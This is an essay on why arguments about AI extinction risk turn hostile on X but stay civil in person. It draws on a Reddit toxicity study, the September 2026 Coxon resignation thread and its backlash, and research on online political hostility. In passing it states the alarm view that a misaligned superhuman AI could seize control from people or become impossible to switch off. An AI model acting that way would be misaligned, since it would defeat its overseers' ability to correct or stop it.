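# Why arguments about AI risk go worse on social media than face to face

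## The dispute, the formats compared, and what makes an exchange good

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction. People argue about it on social media, in essays and web forums, on debate stages and in closed meetings. Those who argue in several of these places often report that the dispute turns hostile and uninformative on X (called Twitter until July 2023) but stays civil and useful in person. This pattern might be an illusion. Even if it is real, social media differs from face-to-face conversation in many ways besides the screen, and it isn't obvious which differences make the arguments worse. Few researchers have studied arguments about AI risk directly. Most of the relevant evidence concerns political argument, and it is uncertain how far it applies to AI risk.

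### What people disagree about

The case for alarm starts with the several companies trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. They may succeed soon. No one yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the aims its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A system with the wrong aims and more ability than its makers could take control away from people or kill them, and humanity would get no second try. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds the strong version of this view. In The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, he warns that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

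Opponents can reject any step in the argument. Some doubt that such systems are close. Others expect them soon but think developers will find and fix the faults. Still others object mainly to the remedy. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* lists several of their worries, including that governments will abuse the power to regulate, that large companies will use safety rules to shut out small ones, and that people will die because better technology was delayed. Some people think the whole subject draws attention away from harm that AI already does. So two people who disagree about AI risk may be disagreeing about timing, engineering, regulation or priorities without realizing which.

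### The camps in late 2026

People who expect catastrophe, or who take it seriously enough to want strong measures, often hear themselves called "doomers", and often as an insult. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, files a wide range of people under the word:

- Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic
- the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio
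- the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity

Amodei's company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable AI systems, and Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building them. According to Justen, some people in Yudkowsky's circle consider Anthropic hypocritical, while others, closer to the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), see it as the cautious company that has to stay at the frontier for its safety work to matter. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that takes money from that funder.

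Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster and mostly without regulation. According to eNCA, they include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House "AI czar" David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Huang, who calls this nonsense. Experts are on both sides. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed their warnings of existential danger as overblown.

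Justen traces the accelerationist movement to Twitter culture in late 2022, when it took the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Fewer people use that name now, and much of the movement's outlook has passed to the technology investors around President Trump. This history makes the platform harder to judge, because one side of the dispute formed and learned to argue there.

Each side also has a theory about the other's motives. Accelerationists accuse people who warn about AI of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Johnston (2026), writing from the safety side in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks.

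A third camp argues that AI is hurting people now. Internet of Bugs makes this case bluntly in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, citing disinformation, faulty facial recognition, invented court cases and lost work. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, known for studying bias in AI systems, belong to an older and more academic part of this camp. Many in the camp resent the attention that extinction gets.

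Some people fit under none of these headings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal technology", as transformative as electricity or the internet, and that both the utopian and the apocalyptic forecasts mislead. Their essay drew wide attention, but as Justen notes, nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom in a November 2026 essay (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*), and many people would accept one without the other. Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while working to keep regulation light, and OpenAI talks about AI's dangers while accelerating its development. Populists on the American right, such as Steve Bannon, distrust the technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious values. In July 2025 they joined left-wing senators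 in opposing a bill to punish states for regulating AI, which failed by 99 votes to 1.

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices in a debate that many people see as having two sides. A forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, gives a simplified account that still has three groups: doomers, boosters and "realists", who see serious risks in AI but don't think extinction should be a big worry now. On almost every important question, two of the groups agree against the third. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that talk of extinction is a harmful distraction. Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing extremely fast and that realists refuse to see it. Someone who posts a warning about AI may therefore get two hostile replies that contradict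 each other, and an answer that satisfies one critic tends to confirm the other's suspicions.

### How an argument on X works

Someone arguing on X with a free account gets 280 characters per post, or roughly two or three sentences. Paying users get up to 25,000, including in replies and quote posts. One X help page, *How to Post*, still gives 4,000, which Eden's *The X character limit, explained* identifies as the limit from 2023. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists the cheapest plan with longer posts at $8 a month. Subscribers can also publish "Articles" of roughly 100,000 characters, or about 15,000 words, according to OpenTweet, a vendor of posting software.

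So users who pay can now write long posts. But as Eden points out, the feed shows only about the first 280 characters and hides the rest behind a "Show more" link, so a reader who scrolls past sees no more than a short post would hold. A free user who needs more room writes a thread, a chain of short posts, and other users can share any one of them without the rest.

Anyone who disagrees with a post has two main ways to answer. One is a reply, which sits under the original post. It also appears in the feeds of people who follow both writers, and of others if X's software rates it as relevant to them, according to X's *About different types of posts*. X ranks replies rather than listing them by time, and may place one higher if the original author has responded to it, if the reader follows the person replying, or if that person pays for a subscription. In July 2026, X gave a further boost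 to replies from people the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

A quote post shows the original message with the critic's comment on top and goes to the critic's own followers, as X's *How to Repost* explains. Suppose a researcher with 2,000 followers writes something and a critic with 200,000 quotes it. Up to a hundred times as many people may now see the claim, nearly all of them under the critic's comment. If the researcher replies, the reply goes mainly to people who follow both, and if the researcher quotes the critic back, that post goes to the original 2,000. Most of the critic's followers may therefore never see the researcher's answer, even though neither writer has behaved badly.

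Readers see posts on X through one of two feeds. "Following" shows only posts from accounts the reader has chosen. "For you" adds posts from strangers. Software selects these from over 500 million posts a day, according to X's *Our approach to recommendations*, using signals such as likes, reposts, replies and popularity among the people the reader follows. The company keeps adjusting the selection. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced better predictions of reading time, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effects unclear.

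Each post shows how many likes, reposts and replies it has, and each profile shows a follower count. Both parties and any onlooker can compare these counts during the argument.

Revising a stated view is awkward on X. Paying users can edit original posts and quote posts up to five times within an hour, but nobody can edit a reply. Someone who changes their mind a day later has to delete the old post or write a new one, and the people who saw the mistake may not see the correction.

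### Four measures of a good exchange

Civility is the quality people usually have in mind when they say that an argument went well. It is one of four that matter, and "exchange quality" means all four together:

- Low hostility: few insults, sneers or accusations of bad faith.
- Accurate understanding: each person could state the other's view in words the other would accept.
- Finding the crux: the two identify a premise such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion.
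- Warranted change of belief: people move as far as the reasons they have heard justify, which is sometimes a long way and sometimes not at all.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Ana posts that no company should train an AI system more capable than people until someone can show how to control it. Ben replies that he respects her concern, but people panicked about the railways too, and the railways turned out fine. Ana thanks him and says she felt the same a few years ago. Ben says it is a pleasure to talk to someone so thoughtful, and that he is now a little more worried.

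The exchange does as well as it could on hostility, since nobody was rude, but badly on everything else. Ben misread Ana's claim about one kind of system under one condition as a general fear of new machines. Ana never asked what he meant by the railways, so she couldn't state his view either. If she had asked, he would have said that faults in AI will show up early and on a small scale, while people can still learn from them, as they learned from railway accidents. She thinks the first serious fault may come in a system that nobody can switch off. The crux is whether faults will show up early and on a small scale, and neither of them got near it. If Ana came to expect small early faults, she would drop her demand, and if Ben stopped expecting them, he would support it.

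Ben changed his mind because Ana was polite. She gave him no reason to be more worried, and a ruder person with the same post would not have changed his mind. A survey before and after would still record the exchange as successful persuasion.

A sneering reply can also be useful, to anyone who can stand to read it, if it picks out the exact premise on which the other person's argument depends. Hostility is the easiest of the four to measure, since an outsider can count insults or ask people how they felt. To test understanding, a researcher has to question both parties. To judge whether a change of belief was warranted, someone has to decide what the reasons justified, and on AI risk the people qualified to judge this disagree among themselves. Evidence that a format makes discussion more civil therefore doesn't show that it improves understanding or leads to warranted changes of belief.

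### What differs between a feed and a room

People who compare "online" with "in person" usually have an X thread and a private meeting in mind. AI-risk arguments could also take place in any of several formats between these two. The entries below describe the typical case.

| Format | Audience | Live response | Voice and face | Length | Repeated contact | Who chooses to attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
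| X thread | Public; each writer's followers, plus strangers | Sometimes; gaps of minutes to days | No | 280 characters a post, or 25,000 for paying users | Possible, but often between strangers | Anyone who sees the post and feels like replying |
| Long forum post | Public, but mostly regular readers | No; comments over hours or days | No | Thousands of words | Common among regulars | People who already read the forum |
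| Public letters | Readers of the publication | No; days or weeks between letters | No | Essay length | Several rounds between the same writers | Writers who agree to answer each other |
| Anonymous one-to-one chat | None, apart from any researchers | Yes | No | Short messages over some minutes | Usually none | Volunteers, often for pay |
| Staged debate | A hall, and later viewers of the recording | Yes | Yes | One or two hours | Little | Speakers who accept an invitation; an audience that wants a contest |
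| Private workshop | The other participants | Yes | Yes | Hours or days | Yes, often continuing afterwards | Invited people who give up the time |

The top and bottom rows differ in every column. Even if each feature raised or lowered the quality of an exchange by a fixed amount, comparing X with a workshop would give only the sum of six effects, not the size of each. Features may also interact, which would make their effects harder to separate. For example, an audience might do little harm when the speakers can see each other's faces but a great deal when they can't. With only two settings for each feature, there are 64 possible formats, and this comparison covers two of them. The same problem applies to the hostility gap, the finding that people rate online political discussion as more hostile than offline discussion.

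Comparing formats that share more features helps narrow down the cause. An anonymous chat takes place online, in text, between strangers, but without an audience. If arguments there go well, text and anonymity can't be enough to make arguments go badly. A staged debate has voices, faces and live responses, but also a crowd to please, so a debate that goes badly would suggest that being in the same room isn't enough to make an argument go well. Online settings also vary, even within X, which offers private messages and live audio rooms alongside the public feed.

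The first five columns cover features that can change how a person behaves, but the last affects who takes part. Someone who gives up a weekend to discuss AI risk with opponents was probably already more patient and curious than the average participant in an X thread, and might have been pleasant on X too. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the people, a researcher would have to recruit one group and randomly assign its members to formats that differ in only one column.

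## What AI-risk arguments on social media look like

People remember cruel replies better than dull ones, so the claim that AI-risk arguments go badly on social media needs checking before anyone explains it. There are two main sources of evidence, and both have gaps. The first is a large count of hostile posts about AI on Reddit, where much of the fighting is about AI art rather than AI risk. The second is a single quarrel about AI risk on X in September 2026, and the fullest record of it comes from a campaigner for one side.

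### Counting hostile posts on Reddit

Reddit consists of separate communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic and moderators. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 931,640 posts from 25 of them, written between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Twenty-one of these communities exist to support, oppose or debate AI. The other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, discuss AI in general. About 336,000 posts remained after the team removed deleted posts and those with almost no text.

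A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and "likely to make you leave a discussion". Harsh criticism of an AI system or company didn't count unless it turned insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand. The team tested eight language models against those labels and had the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, label the rest. On the hand-labelled posts, this model caught 88 of the 112 posts the researchers had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 32 others. Ten of the 24 it missed were sarcasm or mild derision aimed at people. These misses are worrying because educated people who despise each other's views often write that way.

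Zhang and colleagues found that 30.0% of posts were toxic in communities devoted to the fight over AI, against 4.4% in general ones. In the human labels alone, 105 of 382 posts (27%) from the first group were toxic, against 7 of 384 (2%) from the second, so the model's mistakes can't explain a gap that large. Giving every community equal weight still leaves 26.3% against 4.4%, so a few huge communities don't explain it either.

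The targets of toxic posts also differed by community. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who use or defend it. The three largest anti-AI communities account for most of those attacks, while several smaller ones directed their abuse at AI systems and AI-made images. In the general communities, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. So abuse on r/ChatGPT will mostly target ChatGPT or OpenAI, and abuse on r/DefendingAIArt will mostly target artists and their supporters.

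Neither camp is clearly more toxic. The pro-AI communities had a toxicity rate of 35.6% and the anti-AI ones 29.1%, but 94% of the pro-AI posts came from one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt. The other three pro-AI communities had a combined rate of 9.8%. Rates varied so much between communities that the difference between the camps could easily be due to chance.

The share of toxic posts in the fighting communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off. In March 2025 ChatGPT gained a new image generator, and a row broke out over pictures imitating the film company Studio Ghibli. The number of posts in these communities rose by 141%, but the toxic share barely changed. Regular readers that month would have seen more than twice as many hostile posts because there were more posts overall, and they might well have concluded that people were getting nastier.

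Only 11.4% of the 175,246 authors across all 25 communities ever wrote a toxic post, though nearly three quarters of the authors posted only once and so had little opportunity.

It is doubtful how far this applies to AI risk. Five communities named after AI art or artists supplied 37% of the posts from the fighting communities, and many of the rest complain about low-quality AI content. Only one of the 21, r/AIDangers, has a name that suggests AI risk. It contributed 1,467 of the 64,776 posts, or about 2%. Zhang and colleagues show its toxicity rate only as a point on a chart. They excluded r/ControlProblem, a long-standing forum about controlling advanced AI, because its subject was too narrow for their set of general communities. But people discuss superintelligence and extinction in r/singularity, and the general communities as a group stayed below 8% toxic in every month. This is weak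 evidence that the topic alone doesn't make people abusive.

The labels also cover only opening posts, because Zhang and colleagues left out the comments, where people answer each other. An insult posted in an anti-AI community usually reaches a friendly audience rather than its target, so it shows how one camp talks about the other but little about how the two argue when they meet. They do meet in r/aiwars, which supplied nearly all the posts in the two mixed communities. The toxic share there was 24.7%, a little lower than in the one-sided communities but still more than five times the general rate. Elsewhere, the camps often keep each other out. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI community were banning pro-AI users by hand while the bots that normally did so were down. By 2026, a poster in a pro-AI community was asking for a bot to ban anti-AI users.

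### The Coxon thread and the backlash

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In the thread, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Ough, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, 2026). By Wednesday the thread had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Later that month Johnston put the total at 173 million.

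Other insiders had said much the same to far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, reached about one million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon drew more attention because Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, credits a year of startling AI news and the attention that fear attracts. Neither explanation requires Coxon to have had a better argument than Leike. A claim can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so 173 million views are no evidence that it is right.

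The first prominent replies were about as useful as short posts get, because senior Anthropic employees stated probabilities and conceded gaps in their own company's plans. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, posted a thread in response, and a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, asked for action.

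The attacks began almost at once. Parker Thayer, a researcher who follows political funding, described the thread as the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. He had noticed that people worried about extinction spread the thread in its first minutes, when attention has the most effect on X's software. Elon Musk, who owns both X and an AI company, replied that someone had been preparing this "psy op" for a long time. Ough reported both remarks that week.

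In the following days Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development at the leading companies, and the White House took the opposing side. On Monday 14 September President Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

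*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains why effective altruism was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of the movement's members leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. Critics who would struggle to rebut an argument about superintelligence can instead portray the person making it as a member of an odd elite.

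Johnston tried to measure this by using AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X, identifying dozens of accounts pushing the attacks, and sorting their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All these arguments had been around for a long time, and each spiked after the resignation. Much of the posting came from accounts with ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups. Some came from commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as company hype.

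Johnston campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, and the study's design favors the same side. Johnston searched for attacks on safety advocates but not for insults from them, so the study can't show what share of AI-risk posts that month were hostile or whether safety advocates were any more polite. The timing is better supported, and so is the administration's role, which Scribner and Forlini report separately. The share of the backlash attributed to industry insiders depends more on which accounts Johnston chose to count.

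The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the administration's campaign began. Johnston cites polling that the subject gained more public attention in a week than in the year before. It is hard to say whether people had good reason to change their beliefs. The agreement of several Anthropic researchers with a departing colleague is some evidence, at least for people who hadn't known about it. But Hinton and others had been giving similar warnings for three years, and most of what was new was the number of people involved.

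### Premises and motives

A reply to a warning about AI can address the person giving the warning or a premise about the technology, such as whether a superhuman system would escape control. Many replies in September instead attacked the proposed remedy. The table sorts the lines of attack that Johnston and the news reports describe.

| Line of attack | Made by | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
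| Effective altruism is a "doomer cult" | Accounts Johnston studied | The speaker's group |
| AI safety belongs to the "woke left" | Accounts Johnston studied | The speaker's politics |
| The Coxon thread was a planned PR operation | Thayer, Musk | The speaker's motives |
| AI companies talk up danger to win rules that shut out rivals | Critics Ough describes | The speaker's motives |
| METR can't be trusted to test models independently | Accounts Johnston studied | The speaker's interests, and whether one remedy would work |
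| Existing liability law is enough | Accounts Johnston studied | The remedy |
| Slowing down would let China get ahead | The Trump administration | The remedy |
| "The robots will not be taking over" | Trump | A premise about AI |

Only the last row denies a premise about AI, and it does so without giving a reason. The two rows above it are proper arguments that someone who wants regulation ought to answer, but a person could accept both and still expect a catastrophe. Each row is a kind of argument, not a single post, so the table doesn't show how common each kind was.

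The critics would object to this way of sorting because they think the money and the organisation matter most, and some of what they allege is true. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another big funder, is partly funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic, as Thayer noted. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's systems, is funded by a $36 million grant, and the next wave of such money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. So some of the organisations that warn about AI stand to get richer if AI companies prosper.

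Bass (2026) took this furthest, in a long post on X that called for a congressional investigation. By Bass's figures, the Anthropic shares held by Moskovitz's foundation grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. Money from the same foundation reaches METR, which Amodei had proposed as an outside tester of Anthropic's models, and a centre that supports journalism about AI. Bass concludes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but this doesn't follow from the funding. A tester whose donors own shares in the company has an indirect conflict of interest, which is a good reason to want other testers as well, but that is very different from being paid by the company. It also isn't obvious that a tester in this position would exaggerate the danger, since a donor who cared only about the share price would want METR to find Anthropic's models safe.

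Safety advocates do organise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a San Francisco Bay Area gathering that April, five months before Coxon's thread, where a panel taught people how to talk to the public about AI catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported on the movement's election spending in October. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources for the claim that a PR firm that represents prominent safety advocates booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was working with no outside organisation. Johnston grants that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public.

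Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, makes a better argument than most of the posts on X. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI himself, accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere but objects to the popular story that a programmer suddenly became frightened by his own work. According to Goertzel, Coxon had links to effective altruism before he worked on a leading AI model, including a 2022 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, though Goertzel calls the exact sum gossip. If that is right, Coxon's departure is weaker evidence about conditions inside the companies, because he was already worried when he arrived.

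That objection works because Coxon was asking readers to trust him. His thread, which had 173 million views, was mostly an insider's testimony, so it was reasonable to ask what he believed beforehand and what he stood to gain. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he left before any of his shares vested. A speaker's motives matter much less when anyone can check the steps of the argument. For example, the claim that developers can't yet verify what a system is aiming at is no weaker when a paid lobbyist makes it. Insider warnings spread better than technical arguments, but they are much easier to answer by attacking the insider.

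The motive question was almost certainly not a crux for either side, even though much of the argument was about it. If the whole funding story were true, people who had relied on Coxon's word should be less worried, but the chance that a superhuman system escapes control would be the same, and Hubinger would have no reason to revise that 10%. If someone instead proved that the thread was one man's spontaneous act, it is hard to believe that Thayer or Sacks would start supporting strict regulation. Musk, for example, called the affair a psy op and, within weeks, joined Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in backing ways to "pace" the most advanced AI development.

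The safety side does this too. Johnston's article responds to the charge of running an influence campaign by making the same charge against the accusers. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that their arguments about liability law are wrong. Coxon's thread accused two companies of gambling with people's lives, which is a charge about their conduct as well as a claim about the technology.

In October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, alleged online that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Safety groups in turn accused the companies of trying to intimidate their critics.

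In 2023, the most bitter quarrel was between people who all thought AI was dangerous. When the open letter calling for a pause came out that March, Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors replied that it focused on imagined future dangers at the expense of present ones. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. Some critics also objected to using "safety" to refer only to extinction, arguing that this would exclude the harm a biased police algorithm does to people it misidentifies. Much of the fight that followed took place on Twitter. It was largely about priorities, and it remained hostile even though both sides could have been right about the harms that worried them.

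### Bluesky, and the missing count for X

Bluesky is a smaller network that works much like X, with short public posts, replies, reposts and quote posts. Researchers who studied discussion of AI there found little polarization, which suggests that short public posts alone don't split people into hostile camps over AI.

Bluesky's low polarization may reflect who joined more than how the network works. Bluesky grew largely by taking in people who had left X, many of them on the political left, and accelerationists had little reason to follow. A network where most people share a view will look unpolarized even if they are rude about those who don't. Zhang's one-sided subreddits, for example, are full of abuse for people who aren't there.

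Johnston's collection is the closest thing to a measurement of AI-risk argument on X in 2025 or 2026, but it doesn't show what share of all such posts its examples represent. A proper count would start from a random sample of posts about AI risk, with their replies and quote posts. Researchers would label each for hostility and for whether it addresses a premise, a remedy or a person, then do the same for another contested subject on X. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their own work to X. The comparison subject matters as much as the sample, because people on X are also rude about football and tax policy, and arguments about AI risk may be no worse. It would also help to sample ordinary weeks, since September 2026 was about as unusual a period as AI-risk argument has ever had. People do also argue about extinction online at length and in an orderly way, as Pinker and the blogger Scott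 Alexander did in their public letters.

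## Whether the same people are more hostile online than in person

Counting insults on Reddit or X can show that people argue about AI with contempt, but not whether they would behave any better in person. Finding that out requires questioning or observing the same people in both settings. Researchers have done this for politics in general, and most of the work comes from a circle around Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark. They found that hostile people are about equally hostile online and in person. That finding has held up fairly well for ordinary people who argue about politics, but it is much riskier to apply it to experts who fight on X and then meet at a workshop.

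### Mismatch and connectivity

Human psychology developed for dealing with a small number of people face to face. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, list four ways in which online discussion differs. It gives few cues from faces and voices, lets people hide who they are, makes it easy to leave one community for another, and puts remarks in front of strangers who may read them years later. The mismatch hypothesis blames the hostility gap on these differences. It comes in three forms:

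- Change: people who are agreeable in person lose empathy or self-control online, partly because they can't see whom they are hurting.
- Selection: people who already like a fight prefer to have it online, where the other person can't easily hit back.
- Perception: readers find a remark more hostile on a screen than they would across a table.

According to the connectivity hypothesis, the same people insult others at dinner and on social media, but four people hear the insult at dinner and thousands may read the one online. If this fully explains why online arguments seem more hostile, two people who argue about AI risk on X will be just as rude in person, though fewer people will see it. Meeting in person should make both of them kinder if being online is what makes them more hostile.

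### What Bor and Petersen found

Bor and Petersen ran eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark. They chose these countries because politics is polarized and distrustful in the United States but not in Denmark, so a result that holds in both has a fair chance of holding in other rich democracies.

American and Danish participants both rated online political discussions as clearly more hostile than offline ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how aggressive, uncivil and hostile the discussions are, Americans gave online discussions 0.57 and offline ones 0.38. Danes gave them 0.65 and 0.34.

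In the surveys, participants also reported how often they themselves had made political remarks that others could take as offensive or threatening, or that they later regretted. They answered separately for online and face-to-face discussions. In the table, 0 means never and 1 means several times a day. The last column comes from Bor and Petersen's online appendix.

| Study | Participants | Own hostility online | Own hostility offline | Variance in online hostility that offline hostility explains |
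|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, United States | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 79% |
| 2, Denmark | 1,041 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 76% |
| 3, United States | 998 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 4, United States | 770 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 70% |

The percentages mean that participants' hostility in person predicted most of the differences in their hostility online. That alone doesn't rule out the change hypothesis, because if everyone became somewhat ruder online, the same people would still be the rudest and the percentages could be just as high. But average hostility would then be higher online. The averages barely differ, and where they do, people reported slightly more hostility offline. In the first three studies, the model predicted an online score below 0.01 for someone who was never hostile in person.

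About two thirds of the participants in Studies 1 and 2 reported no hostility at all, and so many zeros can make two measures look more alike than they are. Study 4 therefore used a longer list of hostile behaviors, from making fun of opponents to threatening them. Only 22% of participants reported no hostility online, and 18% reported none offline. The correlation between online and offline hostility was still 0.84.

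The people who reported the most hostility tended to score high on "status-driven risk taking". They agreed, for example, that they would enjoy fame and power even at a high risk of assassination. This trait predicted hostility equally well online and offline. If people were hostile online mostly because they lost their tempers, the trait should have mattered less there. People who have trouble controlling their emotions were also more hostile, but no more so online than offline.

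In Study 7, 1,640 Americans answered a Facebook post about immigration and tried to match its tone. Their answers averaged 11 points less hostile than the post on a 100-point scale, though about a quarter were more hostile than the post. Ambitious people were no more likely than others to overshoot in this way, so they can evidently judge and control their tone when they have a reason to. Bor and Petersen conclude that such people use hostility as a strategy. Bor told Ulvgraven (2021), in *The internet does not turn people into trolls*, that they "know that their words hurt" and choose them for that reason.

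The selection hypothesis had slightly more support. Status-seeking people talked about politics a lot in both settings and didn't prefer the internet, but in Studies 1 and 2 peaceful people talked about it less online than offline. As a result, an American's discussion partner had a 59% chance of being above the median in status-seeking online, compared with 52% offline. In Denmark the chances were 62% and 56%. Strangers don't seem to have scared the peaceful people away, because peaceful people hardly ever discussed politics with strangers. They talked mostly with friends and people who agreed with them, and preferred to do it in person. The effect did not appear in Study 4, perhaps because that study took place during the pandemic.

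Bor and Petersen tested perception in two ways, and neither test is strong. They asked people how often their political arguments dragged on, drained them or ended without an apology. Danes found arguments slightly worse offline, and Americans saw no difference. But answers to the eight questions correlated only weakly in the American sample, with a reliability score of about 0.25, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. In Study 5, people read hostile comments and imagined meeting them at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat or on a public forum. The setting made no difference to how offensive they found the comments. Everyone read even the dinner-party remark as text on a screen, though, so the study couldn't show whether a voice or a smile would have changed how the same words came across. One of the comments called people "stupid and irresponsible", which is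 harder to misread than an ambiguous remark, whatever the tone.

### Attacks on strangers

If people behave the same online and in person, something else has to explain why online discussion feels so much worse. In Study 8, Bor and Petersen asked participants from Studies 2 and 3 how often they saw someone insult them, a person they knew, or a stranger. The figures below are calculated from the estimates in the appendix and use the same scale, from never (0) to several times a day (1).

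| Target of the insult | US, offline | US, online | Denmark, offline | Denmark, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Someone the participant knows | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| A stranger | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The Danish numbers fit the connectivity hypothesis very well. Danes encountered only slightly more abuse aimed at themselves online than in person, but more than twice as much aimed at strangers. People rarely overhear strangers quarrelling in private, but a social media feed shows them such quarrels all day.

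The American numbers fit less well. The difference for strangers is only 0.06, while Americans rated online discussion 0.19 more hostile overall. The scales differ, so one can't divide the first number by the second, but such a small increase seems unlikely to account for the whole American gap. Bor and Petersen describe their evidence for connectivity as initial.

### Weak points in the surveys

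People may lie about being rude or not notice it, but Bor and Petersen argue that this matters only if they do it more for one setting than for the other. To check that participants weren't just repeating their earlier answers, Bor and Petersen randomized which setting came first in Studies 3 and 4 and compared only the first set of answers. People still reported slightly less hostility online in Study 3, and there was no clear difference in Study 4. The self-reports also predict behavior to some degree. People who reported more online hostility wrote somewhat more hostile replies in an experiment, and in a separate study of Twitter users, self-reports correlated at 0.30 with the toxicity of their tweets.

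However, nobody checked the offline reports against offline behavior. People may forget a sneer they typed quickly more easily than a row at a family dinner. If so, people who report equal hostility in both settings would be more hostile online.

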